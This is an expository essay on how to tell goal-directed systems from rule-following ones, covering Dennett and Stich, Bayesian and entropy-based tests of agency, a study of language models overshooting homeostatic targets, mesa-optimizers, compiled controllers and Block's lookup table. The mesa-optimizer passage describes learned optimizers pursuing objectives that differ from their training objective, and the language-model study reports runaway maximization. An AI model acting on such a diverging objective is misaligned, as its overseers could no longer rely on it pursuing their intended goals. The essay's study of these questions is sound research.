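Stephen Stich objected that Dennett had detached beliefs too completely from what happens inside a system. *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay from the early 1980s reprinted in Stich's collected papers (Stich, 2011), discusses two robots that Dennett invented as copies of a woman named Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely model Mary's. Sally produces the same actions by a quite different computational method, though her delays and slips may not match Mary's. Dennett held that Mary's beliefs and desires predict both robots' actions equally well, so all three are alike from the intentional stance. The rule machine and the search machine are a much simpler pair of the same kind.

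Stich's first complaint was about rationality. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich two cents too little change for a quarter, Stich assumes that the boy is bad at sums, not that he thinks quarters are worth 23 cents or wants to cheat. But an ideally rational agent cannot be bad at sums, so Dennett's concept of belief rules out the most obvious explanation. Stich also denied that evolution guarantees rationality. An animal that falls ill once and then avoids everything similar to what it ate will have many false beliefs about food, and it may live longer because of them.

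In *True Believers*, which Stich knew, Dennett had already allowed for some irrationality. He wrote that we start by assuming perfect rationality and lower our expectations as circumstances require. He set the details aside, but held that when people contradict or deceive themselves, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe, although when and why this happens is an objective matter. The noisy pictures in *Real Patterns* support him to the extent that a pattern with exceptions is still a pattern. However, Stich explains the boy's mistake by the boy's beliefs and a flaw in his arithmetic, rather than treating it as an exception to the pattern, and this explanation predicts further mistakes. Stich thought Dennett could accommodate this with a family of theories about imperfectly rational agents, but noted that Dennett had never fully endorsed the idea.

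The same problem arises for the badly tuned thermostat that overshoots further at every step. We predict its behavior badly if we assume it wants the room at the setpoint. Dennett would have us switch to the design stance, but an engineer would like to say that the machine has the right goal and pursues it incompetently.

Stich also argued against defining belief by prediction alone. In a 1980 reply to him, Dennett had conceded that learning that certain people were organic puppets controlled remotely from Mars would upset our view of them as believers. Stich asked why it should, since the puppets would be as predictable as before and so would still have beliefs by Dennett's definition. If we would deny that they do, our concept of belief must include something about what produces the behavior. A defender of Dennett could answer that the beliefs belong to the larger system of puppet and Martian,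 but this also requires looking beyond the puppet's behavior.

Dennett had a reason to accept some awkwardness here, because he meant his definition to let the claim that people have beliefs survive almost any discovery about the brain, as he explained in the same reply. Stich took beliefs to be internal states that help cause behavior, and he accepted the risk that there would be no beliefs if the brain turned out not to have the right kind of organization. Stich proposed that we ascribe beliefs by comparing others with ourselves, not with an ideal of rationality.

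None of the three machines is a good candidate for beliefs by that standard, because their internal states have so little in common with ours. But like McCarthy's criteria, the standard allows two machines with the same policy to differ. Unlike the rule machine, the search machine records costs that help cause its output. Similarly, the heat maximizer differs from a jammed heater only if it compares actions internally.

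## Comparing descriptions: behavioral tests that can fail

Every deterministic policy maximizes some utility function, so an observer learns nothing from finding one that fits. A more useful test compares a goal-based description with a rival and penalizes each for its complexity. If "it wants the room at 20 degrees" and "it follows this rule" predict the same outputs, the simpler description scores better. A goal-based description can therefore fail the test, even though some version of it always fits the behavior.

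### Rules against goals

Orseau and colleagues built a test of this kind using Bayesian statistics. They call a system a "device" when they describe it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" when they describe it by a function that it optimizes. The observer starts with a collection of rules and a collection of goals. Each rule has a prior weight, and the weights of all the rules add up to 1. The probability that the collection gives to a record of outputs is a weighted average:

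M_d = sum over all rules of (weight of the rule) × (probability of the outputs under that rule)

M_g is the same kind of average over goals. The observer considers the two collections equally likely beforehand, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the system is an agent is

P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

Averaging penalizes complexity. A collection with a rule for every possible behavior always contains one that fits perfectly, but that rule has only a tiny share of the weight. In a collection of four goals, each can have a quarter of the weight, so if one goal fits about as well as the best rule, the collection of goals will have the higher average.

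They tested this in a grid world with walls and four colored balloons. The system under study is a triangle that moves up, down, left or right. A device looks up its next move based on its last move and what is in front of it, which may be a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons. There are 24 such situations with four possible moves in each, so there are more than 100 trillion deterministic rules. An agent has one of the balloons as its goal and takes a best move toward it, except for occasional random errors. The test averages over all error rates instead of assuming a particular one.

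The score of a device description can be worked out by hand. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the recorded moves under that description, so lower is better, and each additional point makes the record about 2.7 times less probable. When a situation comes up for the first time, each of the four moves has probability 1/4. If the system makes the same move every time the situation recurs, the probability of that move rises to 2/5, then 1/2, then 4/7. A triangle that circles through four situations, about six times each, therefore scores about 18.

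| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, narrowly |

The straight path is about 940 times more probable under the goals than under the rules, while the circling is almost 300 million times more probable under the rules. (For wall-following, the paper gives the device's advantage as 17.24, but its own figures differ by 25.46. Both values favor the device.) The roundabout path shows that an agent need not be efficient. The balloon was hard to reach, so reaching it was stronger evidence for a goal than the detours were against one.

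The random path shows that the test's verdict is only relative. The test gives a probability of 0.92 that the randomly moving triangle is a device, but both descriptions are poor, and the test has no option for "neither". A description that gave each move a probability of 1/4 would give the path a negative log probability of 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, which is lower than that of either collection.

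### Why the thermostat sits on the boundary

Orseau and colleagues consider a thermostat's rule and its goal about equally simple to state. The two also predict the same outputs, so each new observation changes their probabilities by the same factor, and the ratio between them stays at its prior value. If both take 20 bits to state, the odds are even and will still be even after a year of observation. If the rule is three bits shorter, the odds stay at eight to one in its favor. More data does help to distinguish a circling triangle from a balloon-seeker, because those descriptions predict different movements.

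The test classifies the rule machine and the search machine the same way because they share a policy. Orseau and colleagues accept that a system can look like an agent without searching. They discuss the policy network of AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at go. The network can play well by only reacting to the board, without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of it would be an enormous list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at go" is very short, so the case for describing the network as an agent is stronger than it is for a thermostat.

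### What the verdict depends on

The grid-world test includes only four goals, and avoiding walls is not one of them. Its result for the wall-following triangle therefore shows that a rule describes the path better than the goal of reaching a balloon does, but not that the rule is better than the goal of avoiding walls. Orseau and colleagues admit that one may be tempted to ascribe that goal to the triangle, but they think the path no longer looks like an agent's once someone states the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right".

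The result also depends on what counts as having a goal. In another trial, the triangle heads for the magenta balloon but, before reaching it, turns toward the green one. Describing the triangle as a device scores 64.49, and describing it as an agent with one fixed goal scores 92.14. Lower scores are better, so the triangle looks like a device. If agents may change goals, with a small penalty for each change, the agent description's score falls to 30.30, and the same path looks like an agent's.

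A more general version of the test would include every computable rule and every computable goal, halving the weight for each additional bit of description. This would remove the short list of candidates, but a rule could then be any program, including one that contains a planner and a goal and outputs whatever the planner selects. So the device description never has to exceed the agent description by more than the length of the planner, and no record, however long, can favor the agent description by more than that.

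Orseau and colleagues also suggest penalizing rules for computing time, so that hiding a planner inside a rule adds a large penalty. But the agent description still gets no penalty for planning, so almost everything may then look like an agent. To compensate, they propose doubling the penalty for the length of a goal. The factor of two is a choice, and a different factor could change the result for a system near the boundary.

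Counting computing time against a description also makes the comparison depend on the observer. "It wants to win at go" helps predict a player's moves only if the observer can work out good moves. An observer with little computing power may predict a simple player better from a list of its habits, while a more powerful one does better by assuming that the player wants to win. Orseau and colleagues regard this dependence as part of what they are measuring, and call the result a subjective probability.

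### Goals against chance

A different test drops the rival rules and measures how much better a goal predicts a system's actions than random choice does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) call this measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They define a system as goal-directed toward a utility function to the extent that we can predict its behavior well by assuming it optimizes that function.

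Real systems make mistakes, so the hypothesis has to cover different levels of competence. For each level of expected utility that a policy could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything else about the system. For a single decision, this policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility of the action). When β is 0, it chooses at random. As β grows, it chooses the best action more and more reliably. If π is the system's actual policy, π_β is the model policy and n is the number of available actions, then

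MEG = the maximum over β of the average, under π, of log π_β(action) − log(1/n).

For several decisions, the terms are added up and the model policy also takes later utilities into account.

Their first example is a mouse that smells cheese to its left or right and goes toward it with probability 0.8. Cheese is worth 1 and no cheese is worth −1. The best-fitting β is ln 2, which gives the two moves weights of 2 and 1/2, and therefore probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random choice, so its MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two actions.

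Multiplying a utility function by a constant or adding a constant to it does not change the score. The score is 0 for anything the system cannot influence, such as a piece of cheese that an immobile stone cannot reach.

MEG becomes trivial if utility may depend on the system's own actions. Every deterministic policy then gets the highest possible score, because a utility function that rewards exactly the actions the policy takes will predict them perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goal-directedness toward variables that exclude the actions, such as the state of the environment. They conclude that measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward its own output text would tell us little.

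The heated room shows how much the choice of variables matters. Suppose each machine starts at x = −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and acts once, choosing an output of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The highest possible score is ln 5, or about 1.61.

| Machine | MEG toward a hotter room | MEG toward a low value of (x + u)² + u² |
|---|---|---|
| Rule machine and search machine | 0 | 1.61 |
| Heat maximizer | 1.61 | 0.21 |

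The cost function in the right-hand column includes the output u. If utility may depend only on the next temperature, which does not reflect effort, neither the rule machine nor the search machine scores above 0.81 under any utility function. Excluding actions from the utility function therefore blocks the trivial result, but it also halves the score of a machine that actually chooses its output by comparing costs.

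The heat maximizer scores 0.21, even though its outputs produce higher costs than random ones would. Its score is above zero because β may be negative, in which case the model policy gives worse actions higher probability. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a system can therefore score as highly for minimizing a utility function as for maximizing it. They regard this as reasonable in a measure of how unlikely a performance is to be an accident, but note that one could instead give a negative score to any policy that does worse than chance.

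MEG has no counterpart to the device description. If the observer counts a heater with a jammed switch as having five possible outputs, the heater scores 1.61 toward a hotter room, the same as the heat maximizer. The rule "it always outputs 1" would predict the heater just as well, but MEG leaves that rule out of the comparison. A high MEG therefore shows that a goal predicts behavior better than chance, but the goal may still predict no better than a simple rule.

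### The cliff experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure in a 4-by-10 grid. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without stepping onto the cliff along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one extra square up. The goal square is worth 10 points, the cliff squares −10 and every other square −1.

In one experiment, they tested policies that choose the best move except for a set share of errors. MEG toward the true reward was 2.4 when 10 percent of moves were errors, 0.20 at 50 percent, and close to 0 at 90 percent. When they used a small neural network to search for the utility function over squares that predicted best, the scores were higher, at 26.1, 2.9 and 0.09, but also fell as errors increased.

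The other experiment used optimal policies and made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to four. MEG toward the true reward fell from 37.8 for one square to 16.8 for three, and was 18.9 for four. As more policies do well, success becomes weaker evidence that the system is aiming at the goal. The score with an unknown utility function stayed between 32 and 36, because the policies always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed at those alone. (For the single goal square, the search found only 34.3, less than the 37.8 of the true reward. The search gives a lower bound and can miss the best function.)

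The score falls surprisingly far, from 37.8 for an optimal policy to 2.4 for one with 10 percent errors. This is probably because the model policy makes serious mistakes less often than harmless ones, while the tested policies stepped toward the cliff as readily as anywhere else. If so, the score depends on the kind of errors as well as their number, and a goal-seeker whose mistakes do not follow the model will score as less goal-directed than it is.

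The measure also cannot distinguish a final goal from a means to it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect an outcome only through certain intermediate variables, it is at least as goal-directed toward those variables as toward the outcome. For example, a heater installed to keep pipes from freezing is at least as goal-directed toward the temperature around the pipes as toward keeping them intact. This makes goals easier to detect, since an observer can look at the intermediate variables instead of waiting for distant results.

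Tom Everitt, one of the measure's four authors, later led a 2025 evaluation of goal-directedness in large language models, and *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* cites both works. MacDermott and colleagues planned to apply MEG inside neural networks, using utility functions that depend on a network's hidden states, which would make it a partly structural measure. They thought structural approaches might identify a system's goals more robustly, but that behavioral ones were more practical for the time being.

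### Does simplicity find the right goal?

These comparisons rely heavily on a preference for simple descriptions, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that simplicity is not enough. They consider an observer who knows a person's entire policy π and wants to infer what the person values. They split the policy into a reward function R and a planner p, which contains all of the person's rationality and biases and turns any reward function into a policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with π if p(R) = π.

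Compatibility alone rules out no reward function. For any π and any R, there is a planner that outputs π whatever reward it receives, so p(R) = π. This is as easy to prove as the fact that every policy maximizes something, and the obvious response is to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair. They show that three absurd pairs are always among the simplest, apart from a small constant:

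- a planner that ignores the reward and outputs π, with a reward that is always zero;
- a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that same reward.

A program for the true pair can be used to compute π by applying the planner to the reward, and a few extra instructions then turn π into any of the three absurd pairs. So none of the absurd pairs needs a much longer program than the true pair. A similar argument shows that if (p, R) is compatible, then so is (−p, −R), where the planner −p does with any reward what p would do with its negative. For example, a person who competently seeks happiness has the same policy as one who seeks misery but plans exactly backwards, and their descriptions are about equally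 long. Penalizing computing time as well as length does not remove the problem.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the absurd ones, but these results do not prove it. Their reasons are that human biases vary in many specific ways, and that people from different cultures, and even the same person at different times, disagree about what is rational. This argument is plausible for humans but does not apply to a thermostat. We also learn little from the theorem about very simple machines, because the constant it allows for may exceed the length of a thermostat's whole description.

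The theorem does not undermine the tests above, because they answer a different question. Armstrong and Mindermann ask which goal a system really has when its rationality is unknown. Orseau and colleagues ask whether any goal on a list predicts the system better than a collection of rules does, and MacDermott and colleagues ask how much better a goal predicts the system than chance does. Both tests fix the planner in advance, except for one number that represents the system's competence. The observer therefore cannot choose a planner that ignores its reward, so the goal has to contribute to the predictions.

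But the theorem does show that the tests must assume a system's errors are random, or that it makes harmless mistakes more often than costly ones, because neither behavior nor a preference for simplicity can establish this. The tests may therefore classify a system that pursues a goal with a systematic bias as a device or as barely goal-directed. For example, the badly tuned thermostat overshoots further at every step, and simplicity does not clearly favor calling it incompetent over saying that it is perfectly pursuing some other goal.

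The reversed pair (−p, −R) is also a problem for these tests. MEG gives a policy the same score for a utility function and for its negative. The agent test has a related weakness when there are only two actions, because it averages over error rates from 0 to 1, and an error rate of 1 means always taking the worse action. In that case, neither test can distinguish a system that pursues a goal from one that reliably avoids it, unless the observer assumes that systems usually do better than chance.

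The pair with zero reward is a device description in different terms. By the theorem, this description is never much longer than the best description in terms of goals. Orseau and colleagues encountered the same fact when they considered all computable rules and found that a rule could contain a planner. In their grid world, descriptions in terms of goals did better, by a margin that can grow with the record, because they had chosen, reasonably, to restrict the rules to simple tables that could not contain a planner.

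Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that looking inside a system may help. In their example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money, or she may want to lose to Bob because she likes him. One program for Alice estimates her chances from the cards and calls if she is likely to win. Another estimates them from Bob's confident manner and calls if she is likely to lose. Both programs call in this hand, but their code suggests opposite goals. Armstrong and Mindermann caution that an observer could also learn more by watching Alice when she knows Bob's cards, and that the code helps only if a variable with a name like "probability of winning" actually represents that probability.

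### Choosing a frame

In every test so far, the observer has had to choose a list of goals, a prior or a set of variables. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that such a choice is unavoidable. They start from a common account in which an agent has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that each of these four conditions depends on a choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

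An observer may or may not count a stick as part of the person who uses it to feel the way. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the observer includes in a causal model. A fixed policy is adaptive if adapting means changing output in response to input, but not if it means responding differently to the same input. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal "set the temperature to 20", so the observer needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.

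Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. Their examples support the claim that a judgment about agency needs a frame more than the further claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary. An observer who wants to know how hot a room will get has a reason to include temperature among the variables and leave out the thermostat's color. Once the frame is fixed, the result no longer depends on the observer. With the starting points, outputs and cost function given above, the rule machine's MEG is 1.61.

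What counts as behavior also depends on the boundary. If an observer draws it around the whole search machine, the candidates and their costs are internal. If the observer draws it around only the part that computes costs, each candidate is an input and each cost is an output. A test of inputs and outputs would then reveal something with no counterpart in the rule machine. But the observer has to open the machine to draw the boundary there, so this test is structural with respect to the whole machine.

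### A setpoint out of reach

Once we describe a system by a goal rather than by rules or chance, we can also ask whether the goal is to reach some value or to get as much as possible. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) notes that minimizing and maximizing can suggest different kinds of goal, even though changing an objective's sign turns one into the other. If an objective cannot fall below zero, minimizing it suggests a definite desired outcome, whereas maximizing it suggests no limit. In 1982, the researcher Harry Klopf used this contrast to criticize theories of intelligence based on homeostasis, in which a system keeps variables near fixed values. He thought such theories were too limited and that intelligent systems maximize open-ended objectives.

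The two kinds of objective can produce the same behavior for a very long time. Suppose someone raises the rule machine's setpoint by 1,000 degrees while x still measures the deviation from the old setpoint. Its output becomes (1,000 − x)/2, limited to the range −1 to 1, so it is 1 for every x up to 998. The heat maximizer also outputs 1 throughout that range, so no record with x below 998 can distinguish the two machines. MEG cannot distinguish them either, because "closer to 1,000" and "hotter" rank the available temperatures in the same order.

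An observer still learns something as the room heats up, because continued heating rules out low setpoints. Suppose the observer initially thinks the machine is equally likely to be a heat maximizer or a regulator, and that a regulator's setpoint is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 1,000. If the machine still outputs 1 at x = 498, only setpoints of 500 or more remain, and the probability that it is a regulator has fallen from a half to about a third. At x = 898, that probability is about 9 percent. If the observer had allowed setpoints of up to a million, it would still be almost a half at x = 898. The prior over setpoints therefore determines how quickly constant heating becomes evidence of an open-ended objective.

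An observation above 998 degrees would show whether the machine is the regulator or the heat maximizer. At x = 999 the regulator outputs 0.5, at 1,000 it outputs 0, and at 1,002 it cools at full power, while the heat maximizer outputs 1 each time. An experimenter could run the test without heating the room that far by feeding the machine a false reading of 1,002, much as McCarthy's child fools a thermostat with a candle. Someone who opened the machine and found a setpoint of 1,000 could predict the result without running the experiment.

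Without such interference, the difference may never show in a room that leaks heat. In the earlier example, full power brings the temperature no higher than x = 10, so both machines would heat at full power forever. The regulator's objective has a best value, but the machine cannot reach it in that room, so the objective is open-ended there in the sense used here. Better insulation could let the same machine reach that value, so whether an objective is open-ended depends on the surroundings as well as the machine.

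### Language models asked to hold a level

Researchers have used language models to test this distinction, since one can ask a model in plain words to keep a quantity near a target. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave such tasks to two 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. They ran ten trials of 100 steps for each task. At every step, the model read the current level and chose a whole number of units to consume, which raised the level. Random fluctuations then moved the level up or down. The model could not choose a negative number, so if the level was too high, it had to consume nothing and wait. The reward penalized departures from the target beyond a small tolerance.

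Both models mostly succeeded when they had one level to hold. With two independent levels, each with a target of 100, they often started well and then let one level rise far above its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini kept both levels near their targets for about 40 steps, but then kept consuming for the second level when it was already too high, and that level ended 227 units above its target. In another, it raised its consumption from 15 to 325, five units at a time with a few interruptions. The second level finished 10,978 units above its target, while the first stayed within ten units of its own in every step the paper prints.

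Another task had no targets. At each step, the model could collect ten units, divided between two goods, and each additional unit of a good brought less reward. The best strategy was to keep the two totals balanced. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku soon collected only the first good and ended with totals of 1,076 and 154. GPT-4o mini did the same with the second good, even after a hint to balance the two, and ended with 125 and 1,105.

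Pihlakas and Kuriakose say that these failures resemble a runaway optimizer, one that increases a single quantity regardless of everything else. They printed selected excerpts but no overall failure rates, so the excerpts show that such failures occur but not how often. They say their results concern behavior and do not establish a mechanism. The explanations they consider include that the models tend to fall back on unlimited maximization and that they tend to imitate their own earlier answers.

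Comparing the descriptions gives some reason to prefer imitation, at least for the most dramatic trial. "Add five to the last large number" predicts the answers 15, 20, 25 and 30 almost exactly. "Get as much as possible" predicts them badly, because supplies were unlimited and the model could have asked for a million units at once. In the sustainability task, where the model had to harvest a crop without exhausting it, GPT-4o mini kept cycling through the answers 2, 3 and 4 long after the crop had reached its maximum, which is much easier to explain as repetition than as maximization.

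The trials with two goods are less clear. Once a model has given all ten units to one good, "repeat the last answer" and "maximize this good" both predict that it will keep doing so until the trial ends. An experimenter could separate the two descriptions by removing the model's earlier answers from the conversation, since the current totals contain everything it needs for the task. If the model then went back to balancing the goods, it had probably been repeating its earlier answers. If it continued to collect only one of them, maximization would become the better description.

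## Explicit search as the mark of a maximizer

Every test so far judges a system by its outputs. An observer can also look inside the system for the procedure that a maximizer would carry out. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. They regard being an optimizer as a property of the system's internal algorithm, not of its input-output behavior.

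A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer under this definition because it runs no optimization algorithm. The optimizer was the person who designed the cap by searching through possible tools for one that would hold water. Hubinger and colleagues therefore say the cap has a purpose, which is what someone or something optimized a system to do, but no goal, which is what the system itself optimizes for.

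They needed this distinction because machine learning can involve optimization at two levels. A learning algorithm searches through possible settings of a neural network for one that scores well on the programmers' objective. The resulting network may consist only of useful heuristics, or it may carry out a search of its own, in which case they call it a mesa-optimizer. A mesa-optimizer's objective may differ from the one the learning algorithm used. They draw a loose analogy to evolution, which selected organisms for reproductive success. It produced plants, which run on heuristics, and also humans, who make plans and sometimes plan not to have children.

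An observer can attribute an objective to a bottle cap too, but that objective may be no more meaningful than one that rewards the cap for doing exactly what it does. Hubinger and colleagues expected a system that searches to have a more meaningful objective, because choosing outputs by score should push the world in a consistent direction. They called this assumption reasonable but said it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective.

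In the heated room, the search machine meets the definition. The rule machine resembles the bottle cap, because the optimizing happened earlier, when someone worked out that -x/2 minimizes the cost.

### Selection and control

Like the bottle cap, a thermostat fails the definition. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), the AI researcher Abram Demski objected that this groups very different things together. He divided optimization into selection and control. A selection process can try any candidate and get feedback on it, and only its final choice matters. A control process gets a single path through the world. For example, a heat-seeking missile cannot fly to several places and keep the best result, and each correction to its course changes what it can do next.

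Demski placed several systems between the bottle cap and the chess program. The bottle cap has no meaningful sensors or actuators. A thermostat has both and corrects whatever its sensor registers as off target. Plants are like very complex thermostats with no target stored in any one place. A guided missile may have a simple model of where its target is going, but it probably steers by formulas. A chess program uses search to control a game in which every move counts. Demski thought systems start to look like agents somewhere before the chess program. He suggested that someone might invent a measure of "control power" that would rate bottle caps very low and systems with complicated feedback high, whether or not they search.

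The search machine is a controller with a selection process inside it. If it tries outputs spaced 0.01 apart, it scores 201 candidates at every step, but the room receives only one of them. Selection and control can also succeed or fail separately. In the room that loses 0.2 degrees per step, the search machine gets stuck at x = -0.4, as the rule machine does. Its formula for the next temperature, x + u, leaves out the leak, so it predicts that an output of 0.2 will bring the room to -0.2, at a cost of 0.08, the lowest of any output. It therefore selects the best candidate according to its own prediction, but the room stays off target for as long as the leak lasts.

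Demski could not find a single feature that separates selection from control. Perfect feedback does not, because chess programs search with only rough estimates of how good a move is, and a thermostat with a perfect sensor would still be a controller. Nor is it enough to say that a controller has to do well at every step while only the final result matters in selection, because Demski counted natural selection as selection, although it works on living populations that have to survive throughout the process.

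### When a search becomes a formula

Even in the heated room example, a small change can turn a search into a formula. Suppose a designer has the search machine repeatedly improve a single candidate instead of using a list of candidates. The machine starts at u = 0 and computes the slope of the cost (x + u)² + u², which is 2x + 4u. It then subtracts a tenth of the slope from u and repeats the calculation with the new u. At x = 1, its first four new candidates are -0.2, -0.32, -0.392 and -0.435, and after ten rounds it is within about 0.003 of the best value, -0.5. This is gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, and Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers.

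Now suppose the machine subtracts a quarter of the slope instead. The new candidate is u - (2x + 4u)/4, which equals -x/2 whatever u was. The machine gets the exact answer in one round, and the designer can simplify the expression to the rule machine's formula. The machine plainly searches when it subtracts a tenth of the slope, but when it subtracts a quarter, it is hard to say whether it searches very efficiently or not at all.

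Engineers make a similar change deliberately. In model predictive control, a controller predicts how a system will develop over several steps, calculates the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost, carries out the first action and then repeats the calculation from the new state. This takes computing time at every step. Bemporad, Morari and colleagues (2002), in *The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems*, showed how to do the optimization in advance when the system is linear, the costs are quadratic and states and actions are limited. They proved that the best action is a continuous, piecewise linear function of the state, so an engineer can divide the possible states into regions and store one linear formula for each. The running controller only has to find the region containing the current state and apply its formula.

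The rule machine is a compiled version of the search machine in exactly this sense, with three regions. Its output is 1 below x = -2, -x/2 between -2 and 2, and -1 above 2. A controller that adds up the same costs over two steps has five regions:

| Deviation x | Action now | Planned next action |
|---|---|---|
| Below -3 | 1 | 1 |
| -3 to -1.67 | 1 | -(x + 1)/2 |
| -1.67 to 1.67 | -0.6x | -0.2x |
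| 1.67 to 3 | -1 | -(x - 1)/2 |
| Above 3 | -1 | -1 |

Each planned action can be at its upper limit, at its lower limit or in between, so a plan of n actions allows up to 3^n combinations. Two steps allow nine, of which five occur here. Ten steps allow 59,049, although most would never occur in a room with one temperature. In larger systems the number of regions can become a serious obstacle. According to *Complexity Reduction in Explicit Linear Model Predictive Control* (Tøndel and Johansen, 2002), the method's main drawbacks are that the number of regions grows dramatically with the number of states, inputs and constraints, and that the amount of advance computation also grows.

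The controller was already a regulator before it was compiled, just as the search machine is. (Engineers call even the uncompiled version of this kind of optimal controller a "linear quadratic regulator".) By the search-based definition, it was also a maximizer, and compiling it makes it stop being one. The optimizing now happens earlier, in the engineer's computer, so the running controller, like the bottle cap, is a product of optimization that does no optimizing itself.

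For every kind of change that a designer foresees, including a change in the objective, a sufficiently large formula or table can give the same outputs as a search. Suppose fuel becomes more expensive and effort counts double, so the cost becomes (x + u)² + 2u² and the best output is -x/3. Given the new weight, the search machine outputs -x/3 at the next step, while the rule machine goes on using -x/2 until someone works out a new formula. But an engineer who expects the price to change can compile a formula that includes the weight on effort, w. The best output is then -x/(1 + w), within the usual limits, and a machine that applies this formula adjusts to any price without comparing anything.

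### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block took this idea to its limit. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), wanted to refute the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A person can type only finitely many different strings of sentences in an hour.
2. A very large and clever team could therefore, in principle, list every such string that reads as a conversation in which one party's replies are sensible.
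3. A simple machine could search this list for the strings that begin with the conversation so far, pick one at random and type its next sentence. It would have the capacity to respond sensibly for an hour, whatever the other person typed.
4. This machine is not intelligent. It has, in Block's words, "the intelligence of a toaster", and its jokes are the programmers' jokes.
5. So the capacity to respond sensibly is not enough for intelligence, which depends partly on how a system produces its responses.

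A similar argument applies to maximizers. If a system can receive only finitely many different observations in a given time, a table could list the best action for every possible history. A machine that looked up its actions in the table would do as well as the best planner without comparing any two actions.

The fourth premise is harder to apply to maximizing. Most people will agree that Block's machine has no thoughts of its own, but it is less obvious that a table of best actions doesn't maximize, since it gets everything a maximizer would get. On a behavioral definition, the table maximizes by an unusual method. Behavioral and structural criteria therefore classify the table differently, as they do the rule machine, and we need a further reason to prefer one of them. Block's reason in the case of intelligence was that our ordinary concept already depends on how a performance is produced.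 He described a man who seems to play brilliantly against two grandmasters at once, until we learn that he is only passing each one's moves to the other.

Block's machine also exposes a gap in the search-based definition. It searches through possible conversations, which include its own outputs, and could be said to look for strings that score high on the objective "begins like this conversation". To exclude it, the definition has to require a score that reflects how good an outcome is, not just whether an entry matches the input. The same requirement is needed to exclude a compiled controller that searches for the region containing the current temperature.

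The obvious reply to Block is that no such table could exist. He considered a calculation with 10^15 meaningful sentences and about 100 sentences in an hour's conversation, which gives (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 strings. He also described a smaller version, a tree that stores a single reply to each remark. Only the questioner's remarks multiply its branches, so it has 10^(15n) branches after n remarks. That is 10^75 branches after five remarks and 10^90 after six, which exceeds the common estimate of about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. After an hour with 50 remarks from the questioner, the tree would have 10^750 branches.

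For the rule machine, by contrast, a table is practical. With readings in steps of 0.01 degrees between -2 and 2, it needs 401 lines, plus two for everything hotter or colder. It never grows, because the output depends only on the current temperature. If the output depended on the last ten readings within that range, the table would need 401^10 lines, or about 10^26. The objection that a table would be too large is therefore much stronger for conversation than for thermostats.

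Block answered that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. This is a good answer if the claim concerns the meaning of a word, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know what a real machine contains. Dennett proposed amending the behavioral definition so that a system must produce its sensible responses without an exponential explosion of search. Block replied that Dennett had conceded his point, since the amendment places a condition on the processing inside. He added that it is unclear how strict the condition is. Some version of his machine might pass if a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, but human beings might fail if a system has to avoid it altogether.

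Still, as Dennett argued about brains, a real machine that handles more situations than any table could hold must contain something more compact than a table. This does not have to be a search, since the formula -x/2 covers infinitely many temperatures. A neural network might contain a far more complicated formula that does the same for chess positions.

### Compressing a chess engine

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how far this is possible. They took ten million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. Stockfish searched through future moves for 50 milliseconds per estimate. This produced about 15 billion estimates, equivalent to running Stockfish continuously for 24 years. They then trained transformers,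 the type of neural network used in language models, to predict the estimate from the position and the move alone. The largest network had 270 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

The model reached a blitz rating of 2895 against human players on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs there. Ruoss and colleagues suggested that the two groups of players may not be comparable, or that the model's occasional tactical mistakes may do more damage against programs. They also ran a tournament among engines and tested them on 10,000 puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if the whole sequence of moves was correct.

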